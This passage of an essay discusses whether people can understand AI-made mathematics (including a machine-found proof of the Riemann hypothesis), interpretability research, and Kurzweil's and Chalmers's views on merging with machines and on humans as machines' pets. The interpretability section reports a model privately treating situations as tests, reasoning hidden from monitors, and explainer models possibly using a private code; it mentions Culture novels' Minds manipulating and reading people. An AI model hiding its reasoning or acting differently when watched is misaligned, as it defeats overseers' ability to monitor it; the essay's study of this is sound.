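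People could check the answer at once and could soon explain why it works as a counterexample, but they couldn't say how anyone would have thought of it. None of this required a new concept. But the counterexample is a map that fits on three lines, which is about as easy to understand as a machine's discovery could be.

### Proofs that people had to take apart

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, calls it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly two such pairs for each point. Erdős knew of arrangements with more pairs but thought the number could never grow much faster than n, and the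 model proved that it could. Nine outside mathematicians read the proof and verified its reasoning.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of the proofs established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that standard approximation methods are the best available for many problems. Suppose, for example, that you want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are on opposite sides. A standard method always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more would be as hard as solving the problem exactly.

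Lean, another program that checks proofs, had accepted this one. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for years. Her first reaction was that this one "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained about irrelevant citations and earlier work that the paper used without justification. She found that the proof's central idea was a completely new way of encoding information, which she called "some alien craziness".

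Her messages are good evidence that much of the difficulty in following such a proof comes from bad writing. The main claims were scattered through the paper, and she got a usable statement of them by asking OpenAI's model Astra to put them together. Within a day she could also describe the strange code, a better candidate for something beyond human understanding, as a recursive construction with a test for noise, and she expected to learn from it. She would not have got that far if the subject were cognitively closed to her.

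People can also put an AI's ideas into a form they understand before publishing them. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. A method this fast had been known since 1995, but it relied on random choices, and the new one is the first that doesn't. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Since they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas themselves, it would be odd to say that they didn't understand the method, even though they didn't invent it.

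This takes time, and results were arriving quickly. On the day that paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since the late 1970s. In a lecture that summer, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao had already argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion". By that he meant explaining and refereeing results, and eventually giving each its "right proof rather than its first proof".

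### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number. For one million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which here is 1,000. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that hundreds of other results assume that the hypothesis is true.

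On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), which is probably more Lean than humans have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By the next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed that the proof was correct. Several checking programs also verified it, and mathematicians confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis properly and did not exploit a loophole in the software.

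Alpöge did not publish a readable version of the proof. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this a joke and gave the real figure as 60,000. At 20 pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, reading it would take more than eight years. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

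Still, people had some understanding of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and three main moves. The proof first establishes that a certain sum over the primes stays below an upper bound in long stretches of numbers that begin as far out as you like. If the hypothesis were false, the sum would have to exceed that bound. A known symmetry then completes the argument. Mathematicians understand the later moves well, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the bound. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

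Vinge's milder claim needs evidence of an advance that works but that no group of experts can explain. The experts had had about two weeks with the proof, which is too little time to tell whether it qualifies. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians needed about three years to write out the details, even though his papers were short. First proofs are also often much longer than they need to be. Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages in 1799 to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and his proof had a gap, while Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. Alpöge expects his own argument to shrink a great deal, and has said he would bet that most of it is unnecessary.

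In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue searched through chess positions. This judgement is provisional, because Zador is not a mathematician and he produced his map of the proof automatically. If he is right, the proof is hard to follow because it is long, not because it uses concepts that humans can't form. That would fit universality, though a person would still need eight years to follow the proof.

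Although the proof is correct, the Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its $1 million prize for a solution until mathematicians understand the argument and broadly accept it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should give people a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anybody else, and that it can do this only if people can grasp its ideas and share them.

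Mathematicians can now rely on all the results that assumed the hypothesis, just as a patient can benefit from a drug before anyone knows how it works, so "empty" seems too strong. But they usually value a proof for ideas they can reuse on other problems. With only a correct answer, they lack those ideas and have to go back to the machine for the next answer.

### Looking inside the systems

People can study a proof that a machine produced without knowing much about the machine. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system. Engineers know the general design of a language model exactly, because they wrote the program that trains it, but they don't know what training put inside the model. A large language model may contain trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

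Mechanistic interpretability, the ambitious form of this research, tries to turn those numbers into something like a readable computer program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the aim, which included anticipating safety problems in models that nobody had yet built. Two leading teams have since adopted more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and translating its internal activity into ordinary text had proved much easier.

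Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain one way to do this. It uses two extra copies of the model:

1. The researchers record the list of numbers that the original model produces at one point in its work.
2. The first copy turns this list into a short description in words.
3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the list.
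4. Training rewards the copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that left out most of the information would lead to a poor reconstruction, so training pushes the first copy to include what matters. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, such descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests, although its written output never mentioned this. Other methods supported the finding.

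The weakness is that training rewards a good reconstruction whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a sentence about the weather meant something quite different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly requires the text to be faithful. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

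Several popular methods for interpreting AI produce plausible explanations even for networks full of random numbers, which have not learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a result from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation of an AI system against specific alternatives, as researchers would test any other statistical finding.

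Some researchers are still ambitious about how much of a network people can understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, because they misread some early examples. The best known was a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers, though he offers this as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports it. The paper found that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active, and that most of a network's activity matters little. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in their tests raised the model's error by only 2.9 per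 cent.

This is encouraging, but understanding each neuron is not enough to understand the model, because you would still have to work out how the neurons act together. The people who most need an explanation are likely to need it for unusual behaviour, where a description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail.

For a few years people had an easier way to follow how language models reached their answers, because the models often wrote out their reasoning first. This written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In these cases the more capable model was harder to understand, as Vinge would have expected. The reason may have more to do with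 how companies train models than with intelligence, since a company could choose to train a model that writes everything down.

### Why greater minds might be different

AlphaZero surpasses people at a game whose rules humans wrote. Language models learned from human writing, and the theorems they proved in 2026 were mostly ones that humans had already proposed. People therefore knew what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before they had a proof. A superintelligence might work on questions that nobody had thought to ask, and people would then have to learn what a result meant before they could ask why it was true.

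The gap is also small compared with the one Vinge had in mind. Today's systems fall short even of what Chalmers called AI+, and experience with them gives no direct evidence about AI++, his term for superintelligence. If people digest the Riemann proof within five years, they will have caught up with one discovery by a machine of about this ability, but they might still be unable to catch up with a machine that made a thousand such discoveries a day.

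Moshkovitz's use of Astra suggests one way people might keep up. They could ask an AI system slightly more capable than themselves to explain the work of one slightly more capable still, and so on up a chain, so that each system would only have to explain work slightly beyond its own abilities. But an explanation usually loses something. If each of ten links preserved 90 per cent of what mattered, only about 35 per cent would reach the person at the end. People could check some of what they were told, as they did with the Jacobian map, but for the rest they would have to trust every system in the chain to be honest.

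## Kurzweil's case that merging with machines preserves understanding

Someone who relies on a chain of machines to explain things has to take much of the explanation on trust. Kurzweil thinks people can avoid this by merging with the machines. He has given two answers to the claim that superhuman minds are unknowable, and only one depends on merging.

### Reasoning about a place nobody can enter

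In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain is limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second and that civilization will perform 10^60 per second in 2099. He asks how people with such brains could imagine what that civilization will think and do. The comparison is a little unfair because it is between one brain and a whole civilization, but even ten billion brains at his higher figure would manage only 10^29 calculations per second, too few by a factor of 10^31.

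He replies that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without going inside one. He adds that black holes emit particles, called Hawking radiation, that seem to encode what is happening inside. He thinks people can likewise reach "meaningful insights" about the singularity by reasoning about it before it happens.

Physicists can reason about black holes because general relativity has passed many tests elsewhere, and they assume that it still holds some way past the horizon. People have a few theories that might carry over to superhuman minds in the same way, such as the economics that Bostrom relied on and the physical limits that Nielsen described. But these theories support only general conclusions, much as a physicist can measure a black hole's mass but can't tell what fell into it. Kurzweil's comparison therefore supports no more specific conclusions about such minds than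 Bostrom and Nielsen reached.

### Joining the minds that nobody else can follow

Kurzweil also argues, more boldly, that the break in history he predicts would exist only for unenhanced humans, because everyone else would have merged with their technology. In the opening chapter of the same book, which is in the Kurzweil Library, he writes that after that there will be no distinction between human and machine.

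In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes how nanotechnology might connect people's brains to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" (quoted in Morgan, 2025, *The Singularity Is a Mirror*). He forecasts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045" (quoted in The New Republic, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*). He told the podcast network TWiT that he differs a little from other AI experts because he expects AI to "go inside our brain".

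Kurzweil has not changed his mind since. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to read and stimulate the brain with particles that people inhale through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil called smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI and said the aim was to merge the phone with the brain.

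If Kurzweil is right, merging would also keep humans from becoming pets, because the superior minds would be enhanced humans rather than a separate race of owners. He claims that people will understand these minds by becoming them, but he does not say that people can understand them now. He writes that merging will expand intelligence and consciousness so profoundly that "it's difficult to comprehend".

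That depends on who "people" are. In a statement in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil points out that AI "did not come from Mars" and calls it a way of "expanding who we are". If "we" includes everything people have built, then we already understand whatever our machines understand. By that reasoning, we know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, because humans made Claude and Claude proved it. But mathematicians are still working through the proof, and calling Claude an extension of humanity would not help them understand it. Merging preserves understanding only if it gives that understanding to particular people.

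### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers asked what place humans would have in a world that contained AI+ or AI++, and he found four possibilities:

- Extinction: humans do not survive.
- Isolation: humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: humans and machines share a world and interact, with humans as the inferiors.
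- Integration: humans become superintelligent themselves.

Life as a pet would be a kind of inferiority. Chalmers thinks inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly be enormously faster than people, and he fears it would make human lives much less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. He therefore prefers integration.

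This argues that integration would be good for people, not that it will happen. Chalmers hopes that the first superhuman minds will be enhanced humans or copies of human brains, since these would probably keep basic human values. But he thinks a machine with no human origin could easily arrive first, and as of late 2026 that looks far more likely. Integration would then have to come later, perhaps because people had designed the machines to want to enhance humans. Until then, humans would live as the machines' inferiors and depend on them to end that inequality.

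### Vinge's amplification route

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean making people more intelligent with computers, networks and brain interfaces. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a machine from scratch, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. In 1993, he suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test.

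So far he seems to have been wrong about which route is easier, and one of his own proposals shows why. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to find out whether a team could beat either alone. Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and for some years a good player with a program could beat the program by itself. But as the programs improved, people had less to add. Someone who overrules a top program today usually makes its play worse.

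Vinge also considered connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. The billion-line explanation that would take 95 years to read contains 640 billion bits, at 80 characters a line and eight bits a character. A superintelligence would need about 200 years to send it to you at the slower rate and about a week at the faster one.

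But the main problem is understanding the text once you receive it. Your eye is already a fast connection to the optic nerve, and someone could flash the whole billion lines in front of it in a week. You would understand almost nothing, because the brain takes time to make sense of what it sees. Vinge recognized that adding a new high-speed connection to the brain would be vastly harder than using the ones it has. He wrote that sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", but that a brain might learn to use the grid if it developed around it from the embryo onwards. If that is the only way, nobody now alive could have such a connection.

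### Musk's house cat

Elon Musk has used the fear of becoming a pet as an argument for brain implants. Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that he told a conference that year that computers would become so godlike that people would need a "neural lace" in their brains to keep up. According to the South China Morning Post, he thought that even in a mild scenario AI would treat people like pets. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat," he said. His solution, quoted by ScienceAlert, was to add a digital layer that would work with the rest of the brain as the cortex works with the limbic system, a set of older structures involved in emotion.

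Musk founded the implant company Neuralink that year. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by November 2026 about 26 people, all with severe disabilities, had its device, up from seven a year earlier. A robot cuts a hole in the patient's skull and places the device, which is about the size of an American quarter, on the brain. Its 64 very thin wires pick up signals from neurons. A competitor, Synchron, has put a less invasive device in 15 people. No brain implant is on the market in the United States yet, and the head of another implant company guessed that regulators might clear one in three or four years. Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, is still experimenting on mice.

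In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, uses the first Neuralink implant, which he received in January 2024. When he plays chess on a laptop, he decides on a move and thinks about where the cursor should go, and the cursor goes there. Vance's description of AI "fused right into his brain" is misleading, because the implant does the job of his hand and doesn't help him choose the move. Kurzweil's plan requires something that adds to a person's mind.

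Some of the industry's hopes for implants would do little to make users less like pets. Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that an implant might one day predict what a hungry person wanted to eat before she knew herself, and perhaps order it. That would be convenient, but the implant would be serving her much as an owner serves a cat by knowing when to feed it.

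### Who would do the understanding

Suppose the technology works, and you use it to ask why a superintelligence has rejected a plan for a new city. The computers in the cloud might work out the answer and send your brain only a strong feeling that the plan is bad. You would be like the superhuman Vinge imagined, with extraordinarily good intuition and no idea where it came from. You could act on the feeling, but you would understand no more than someone who had read the answer on a phone.

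Alternatively, the new layers might take part in your thinking. Perhaps you could hold ten thousand details of the plan in mind at once, instead of about six, and see directly that the drains would flood the hospital. This would be real understanding, and there is a good case that it would be yours. A person can understand an argument even though no single region of her brain follows it alone. If the added layers worked with the old brain as closely as its parts work with one another, it would seem arbitrary not to count them as part of you.

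The trouble is that the original brain would be a tiny part of the merged mind. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of our intelligence to become "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century. At the lowest reading, one trillion trillion, the biological share would be like a quarter of a teaspoon of water in all the world's oceans. The merged mind could lose its biological part without any noticeable drop in ability. Such a mind might understand everything that other superhuman minds do, but this helps you only if the whole mind is you.

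### Whether the enhanced person would still be you

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhanced themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. She sees a separate danger that microchips may be unable to support consciousness, which would leave something that behaved like you but felt nothing.

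Kurzweil is not much worried about the microchips because he thinks consciousness probably comes from how the brain arranges information. He compares it to a photograph that looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a memory stick. Morgan replies that the mind is immaterial, so no machine can have a mind and no person can merge with a machine. That will persuade only readers who already believe in something like a soul. But Morgan also objects that Kurzweil treats acting conscious as proof of being conscious. This is a fair objection to the photograph comparison, which assumes that consciousness is information that can be copied.

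Chalmers has a better argument. Imagine that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, and you keep saying that you feel fine. If you end up unconscious, your experience must have either vanished at a single step or faded gradually. Replacing one neuron hardly seems enough to end all experience. If your experience faded, at some point you would have lost half of it while sincerely insisting that you hadn't. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that you would most likely stay fully conscious throughout.

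Even if the result of merging with a machine is conscious, it may not be you. Chalmers describes a man called Dave whose brain someone scans and copies into a computer without harming the original. There are now two conscious beings, and it seems natural to say that only the one with the body is Dave. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the body would turn the copy into Dave. But suppose surgeons replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month seems to kill him, so he appears to survive, even though he too ends up entirely in a computer. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement and unsure about sudden copying. Philosophers are divided about a similar case, a teleporter that rebuilds the body from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that the person survives and 31 per cent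 towards the view that the person dies.

These arguments support Kurzweil less than they seem to. In Chalmers's examples, each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, so Dave keeps the same memories, character and abilities, and is no better able to understand a superintelligence than before. Merging would help with that only if it changed how a person thinks, and Schneider's objection is about that change.

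Kurzweil could reply that gradual growth doesn't end a life either. If each improvement made you 1 per cent more capable, you would need about 1,389 of them to become a million times more capable. At one a week, that would take less than 27 years, and no single week would feel like dying. A child becomes an adult in much the same way, and we call them the same person. This seems a reasonable defence of modest enhancement, but it is less convincing for a millionfold change, because small changes can add up to a large one and survival may be a matter of degree.

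Vinge believed that the later mind would contain everything the original was and vastly more, but he was still uneasy about what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the soul it had once been. You may remember caring desperately about a toy when you were four, though you don't care about it now. A mind that had grown a millionfold might regard your marriage or your life's work in the same way. Even if it were you, it might have little interest in protecting what you care about today.

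### Whether merged minds could keep up

Kurzweil gives a reason to doubt that a partly biological mind could keep pace with AI. He wrote in 2005 that the brain's basic operations were several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Suppose the biological brain still has to do 1 per cent of a merged mind's thinking, and the added machinery does the other 99 per cent instantly. The merged mind would be only 100 times as fast as the brain alone, while a machine with no biological brain could be millions of times as fast.

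The machinery could avoid most of the delay by doing nearly everything itself and involving the brain only occasionally. But the brain would then do little more than approve brief summaries of the machinery's work. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. In that case, merging would be a stage in becoming a machine, and the doubts about identity would apply in full.

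Timing is also a problem for Kurzweil's case. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, he stands by the dates he has given for decades, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. If both are right, unenhanced people will spend up to 16 years alongside machines that are at least as intelligent as they are and still improving. An intelligence explosion could easily happen in that time. People might get brain interfaces sooner if AI speeds up the research, but surgeons would still need to follow patients over time, perhaps for five years, to find out whether the devices were safe.

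### People who decline

Some people will not want to merge, and others will be too ill or too poor to do so. The Nation (2026) quotes Kurzweil as saying that if you choose not to upgrade, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The magazine takes this to mean that people must become posthuman or die out. He may have meant only that people who don't upgrade will die of old age, since he expects enhanced people to live as long as they like, but on either reading he offers those who don't merge very little.

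Kurzweil's merger thesis does not answer Vinge for people who stay unenhanced, because only those who merge would understand the new minds. The two men disagree mainly about how many people will stay unenhanced. Kurzweil writes as if there will be hardly any. But only about 40 people now have an implant from one of the two leading companies, and none of those implants makes its user more intelligent.

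People who declined to merge would also have to live with those who accepted. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that amplifying individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously because evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Chalmers, by contrast, finds human-based minds reassuring because they would probably share our basic values. But humans have long kept animals for company, and minds that grew out of human ones are more likely to inherit that habit than machines built from scratch.

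## What it would mean for humans to be pets

Since the nineteenth century, people have compared life under machines to the life of a domestic animal, but they have had different animals in mind and given different reasons why the machines would look after us.

### Horses, dogs and chickens

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were improving much faster than plants or animals, and that a machine's usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He predicted that humans would become the inferior race and be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

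Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to turn the dead ones into new ones. This describes working animals, which are looked after because they are useful, rather than pets. His reason would also stop applying once machines could reproduce without help, which he thought was very distant. The letter is partly a joke, with remarks on the courtship of steam engines, and it ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. He returned to the comparison in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which includes a treatise complaining that many people would accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expected to be better off.

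The best-known line about pets is Minsky's remark about computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970) reported it in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot that could find a ramp and use it to push a block off a platform. According to the article, Minsky feared that computers in charge of an economy or a country's nuclear defences might take control and never give it back, and that people would then survive only because the computers allowed it.

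The quotation needs some caution. Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong and also reported that Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. American Heritage (2001) prints a gloomier version, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that a former associate of Minsky's advised him not to use any outrageous remark that Minsky hadn't made three times. The line is probably best read as a provocation. In both versions, though, being a pet is better than the alternative.

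Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, meant something friendlier. In 1987 the magazine Omni asked him, in *Claude Elwood Shannon*, whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people. He thought so, and added that he could imagine a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". TechRadar presents a longer version of the quote as a warning, even though it ends "and I'm rooting for the machines". Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit in 1989, reports that he doubted machines would take over. He seems to have been thinking more of the companionship between dogs and people than of who would be in control.

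Early in 2015, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, asked whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", as Entis reported in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*. By June he had settled on pets and found the idea comforting. Fortune (2015) reports him telling a conference in Austin that robots would be in charge in a few hundred years and that this would "turn out really good for humans". *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, in ITPro, reports that he had begun feeding his dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. He was optimistic because he thought machines that clever would know they had to "keep nature", which includes humans, and would realize that they needed us. These are reasons for machines to preserve humans or use them as workers, but not to keep them as pets. Musk's complaint about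 becoming a house cat came a year later.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has used two other comparisons. In a podcast interview in June 2025, he said that anyone who wanted to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". He was more hopeful at a conference in Las Vegas that August, where he proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

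### What makes an animal a pet

A pet is kept for attachment or pleasure, depends on its keeper and has no control over how it is kept. A carthorse, a chicken and a baby also live under the power of someone more capable, but they are not pets.

The first part concerns the keeper's purpose. A farmer feeds a sheepdog because it gathers his sheep. If the dog goes lame and he keeps feeding it because he is fond of it, it has become a pet, even though its food and bed are the same as before.

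Dependence is a matter of degree. A cat that eats at three houses and catches mice in between doesn't depend much on any one owner, while a goldfish in a bowl will die if its owner forgets about it.

A pet can influence its owners without controlling the terms on which it lives with them. A cat that cries at five in the morning may well get somebody out of bed, but it can't stop the family from having it neutered, moving to another city or having it put down. A pet may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it, as Sparrow (2023) points out in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

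The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection* (1984) that affection does not soften this power, so a much-loved pet is no less under its owner's control than a neglected one. He called affection "dominance with a human face" and argued that power without affection produces a victim, while power combined with affection produces a pet. Breeders who admired goldfish, for example, bred them to suit human taste, with bulging eyes and long trailing fins. These fish would not last long in a river, so the breeders' fondness made them more dependent on people.

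Tuan applied this to people as well, including the dwarfs whom European rulers kept at court. In 1626, at a banquet given by the Duke of Buckingham, a boy of about seven named Jeffrey Hudson climbed out of a pie. He was about 18 inches tall, and Queen Henrietta Maria took him into her household. He lived there in comfort, but he was kept as entertainment and other people set the terms. In 1644, tired of jokes about his size, he killed a man in a duel.

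Several other relationships share some of a pet's features:

| | Why the stronger party looks after them | Dependent? | Control over the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Attachment or pleasure | Yes | No |
| Livestock | Meat, milk, wool or work | Yes | No |
| Zoo animals | Display, research, saving a species | Yes | No |
| Protected wildlife | The value of a species or a landscape | Hardly | No |
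| Children | Love, and the child's own good | Yes | More as they grow up |
| Pensioners | A legal claim, often earned by past work | For income | Some, through votes and courts |

Pets and livestock differ only in the keeper's purpose, and one animal can be both if two people have different purposes for it. HuffPost's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* tells the story of Peg Leg, a sheep that a little girl was fond of. Her father killed it, served it for dinner, and did not tell her until years later. The girl's affection did not protect Peg Leg, because her father decided what happened to the sheep. If there were many superintelligences, humans would similarly need the affection of whichever ones controlled their food and land.

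An owner is usually attached to a particular animal, while a zoo or nature reserve exists mainly for the sake of a species. Another dog of the same breed doesn't make up for the death of your own, but a zoo that loses a tapir can often replace it. Wardens who protect a herd of deer may let the weak ones starve in a hard winter, which no decent owner would do to a pet. Wozniak's claim that machines will "keep nature" therefore offers some hope for humanity as a whole, but little for any individual person.

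Hinton's comparison to a mother and baby is closer to pet ownership in some ways, since a baby is dependent and loved. But parents are supposed to raise children who can manage without them. A mother who made sure that her son never learned to cook, earn money or leave the house would be treating him more like a pet than a child, however much she loved him. Unenhanced humans would never grow up to match a superintelligence, so they would always be children to a machine with maternal instincts. Whether they were also pets would depend on whether the machine let them make as many decisions as they could manage. Crying also gives a baby influence over its mother but not control, because it depends on her caring.

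Dependence alone doesn't make someone a pet. A retired teacher may rely on her pension for every meal, but she can sue if it stops and vote against a government that wants to cut it. If machines did all the work and everyone lived on a share of what the machines produced, people might be in her position, provided the machines couldn't ignore courts and elections.

### The Culture and the zookeeper

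The best-known fictional humans in this position are in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a rich society spread across many ships and artificial worlds. Vastly superhuman AIs called Minds run nearly all of them. The people live for centuries, work only if they choose to, and spend their time on parties, sport, love affairs and hobbies.

The Culture's people are certainly dependent, since a Mind controls the air on the ship where they sleep. It is less clear why the Minds support them. The Minds don't need human labour, and many of them enjoy human company, which suggests that the people are pets. But humans and machines founded the Culture together, and the Minds generally regard its people as fellow citizens to whom they have obligations. The people also appear to have a good deal of control, since they vote in referendums and can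 leave the Culture.

A recurring worry in the books is how much that control is worth. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game player called Gurgeh into travelling to a distant empire for a tournament. He learns only afterwards that the Minds sent him there to bring the empire down. In *Excession* (1996), one ship's Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, and other Minds despise it for this and give it an obscene nickname. Their contempt gives people real protection, but that protection depends on what the Minds think of one another, much as dogs depend on laws against cruelty that they had no say in.

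The Culture's people are therefore a borderline case. They would be pets if the Minds treated votes as a courtesy they could withdraw and kept humans mainly because they liked having them around. Banks gives evidence both for and against this, which may be why readers still argue about it.

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a harsher arrangement in *Life 3.0* (2017), as one of a dozen scenarios for what might follow superintelligence. In his "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for roughly the reasons we keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It feeds them and keeps them safe, but they are miserable. Tegmark points out that people design zoos for the happiness of visitors rather than pandas, so the humans would probably have less fulfilling lives than the AI could have given them.

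The humans in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario fit the definition of a pet better than most zoo animals do. A zoo keeps a panda for visitors to look at or to preserve the species, whereas Tegmark's AI keeps humans because it finds them interesting itself. These humans resemble fish in a private aquarium more than dogs, though people who look forward to being pets are presumably thinking of dogs. An aquarium's owner likes to watch the fish but may not be able to tell them apart, and so would probably do little for one that fell ill.

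### Why a gap in intelligence does not make a pet

The usual argument that humans would become pets is an analogy. Superintelligences would be to humans as humans are to dogs, and dogs are our pets. But being a pet is only one form of what Chalmers called "inferiority".

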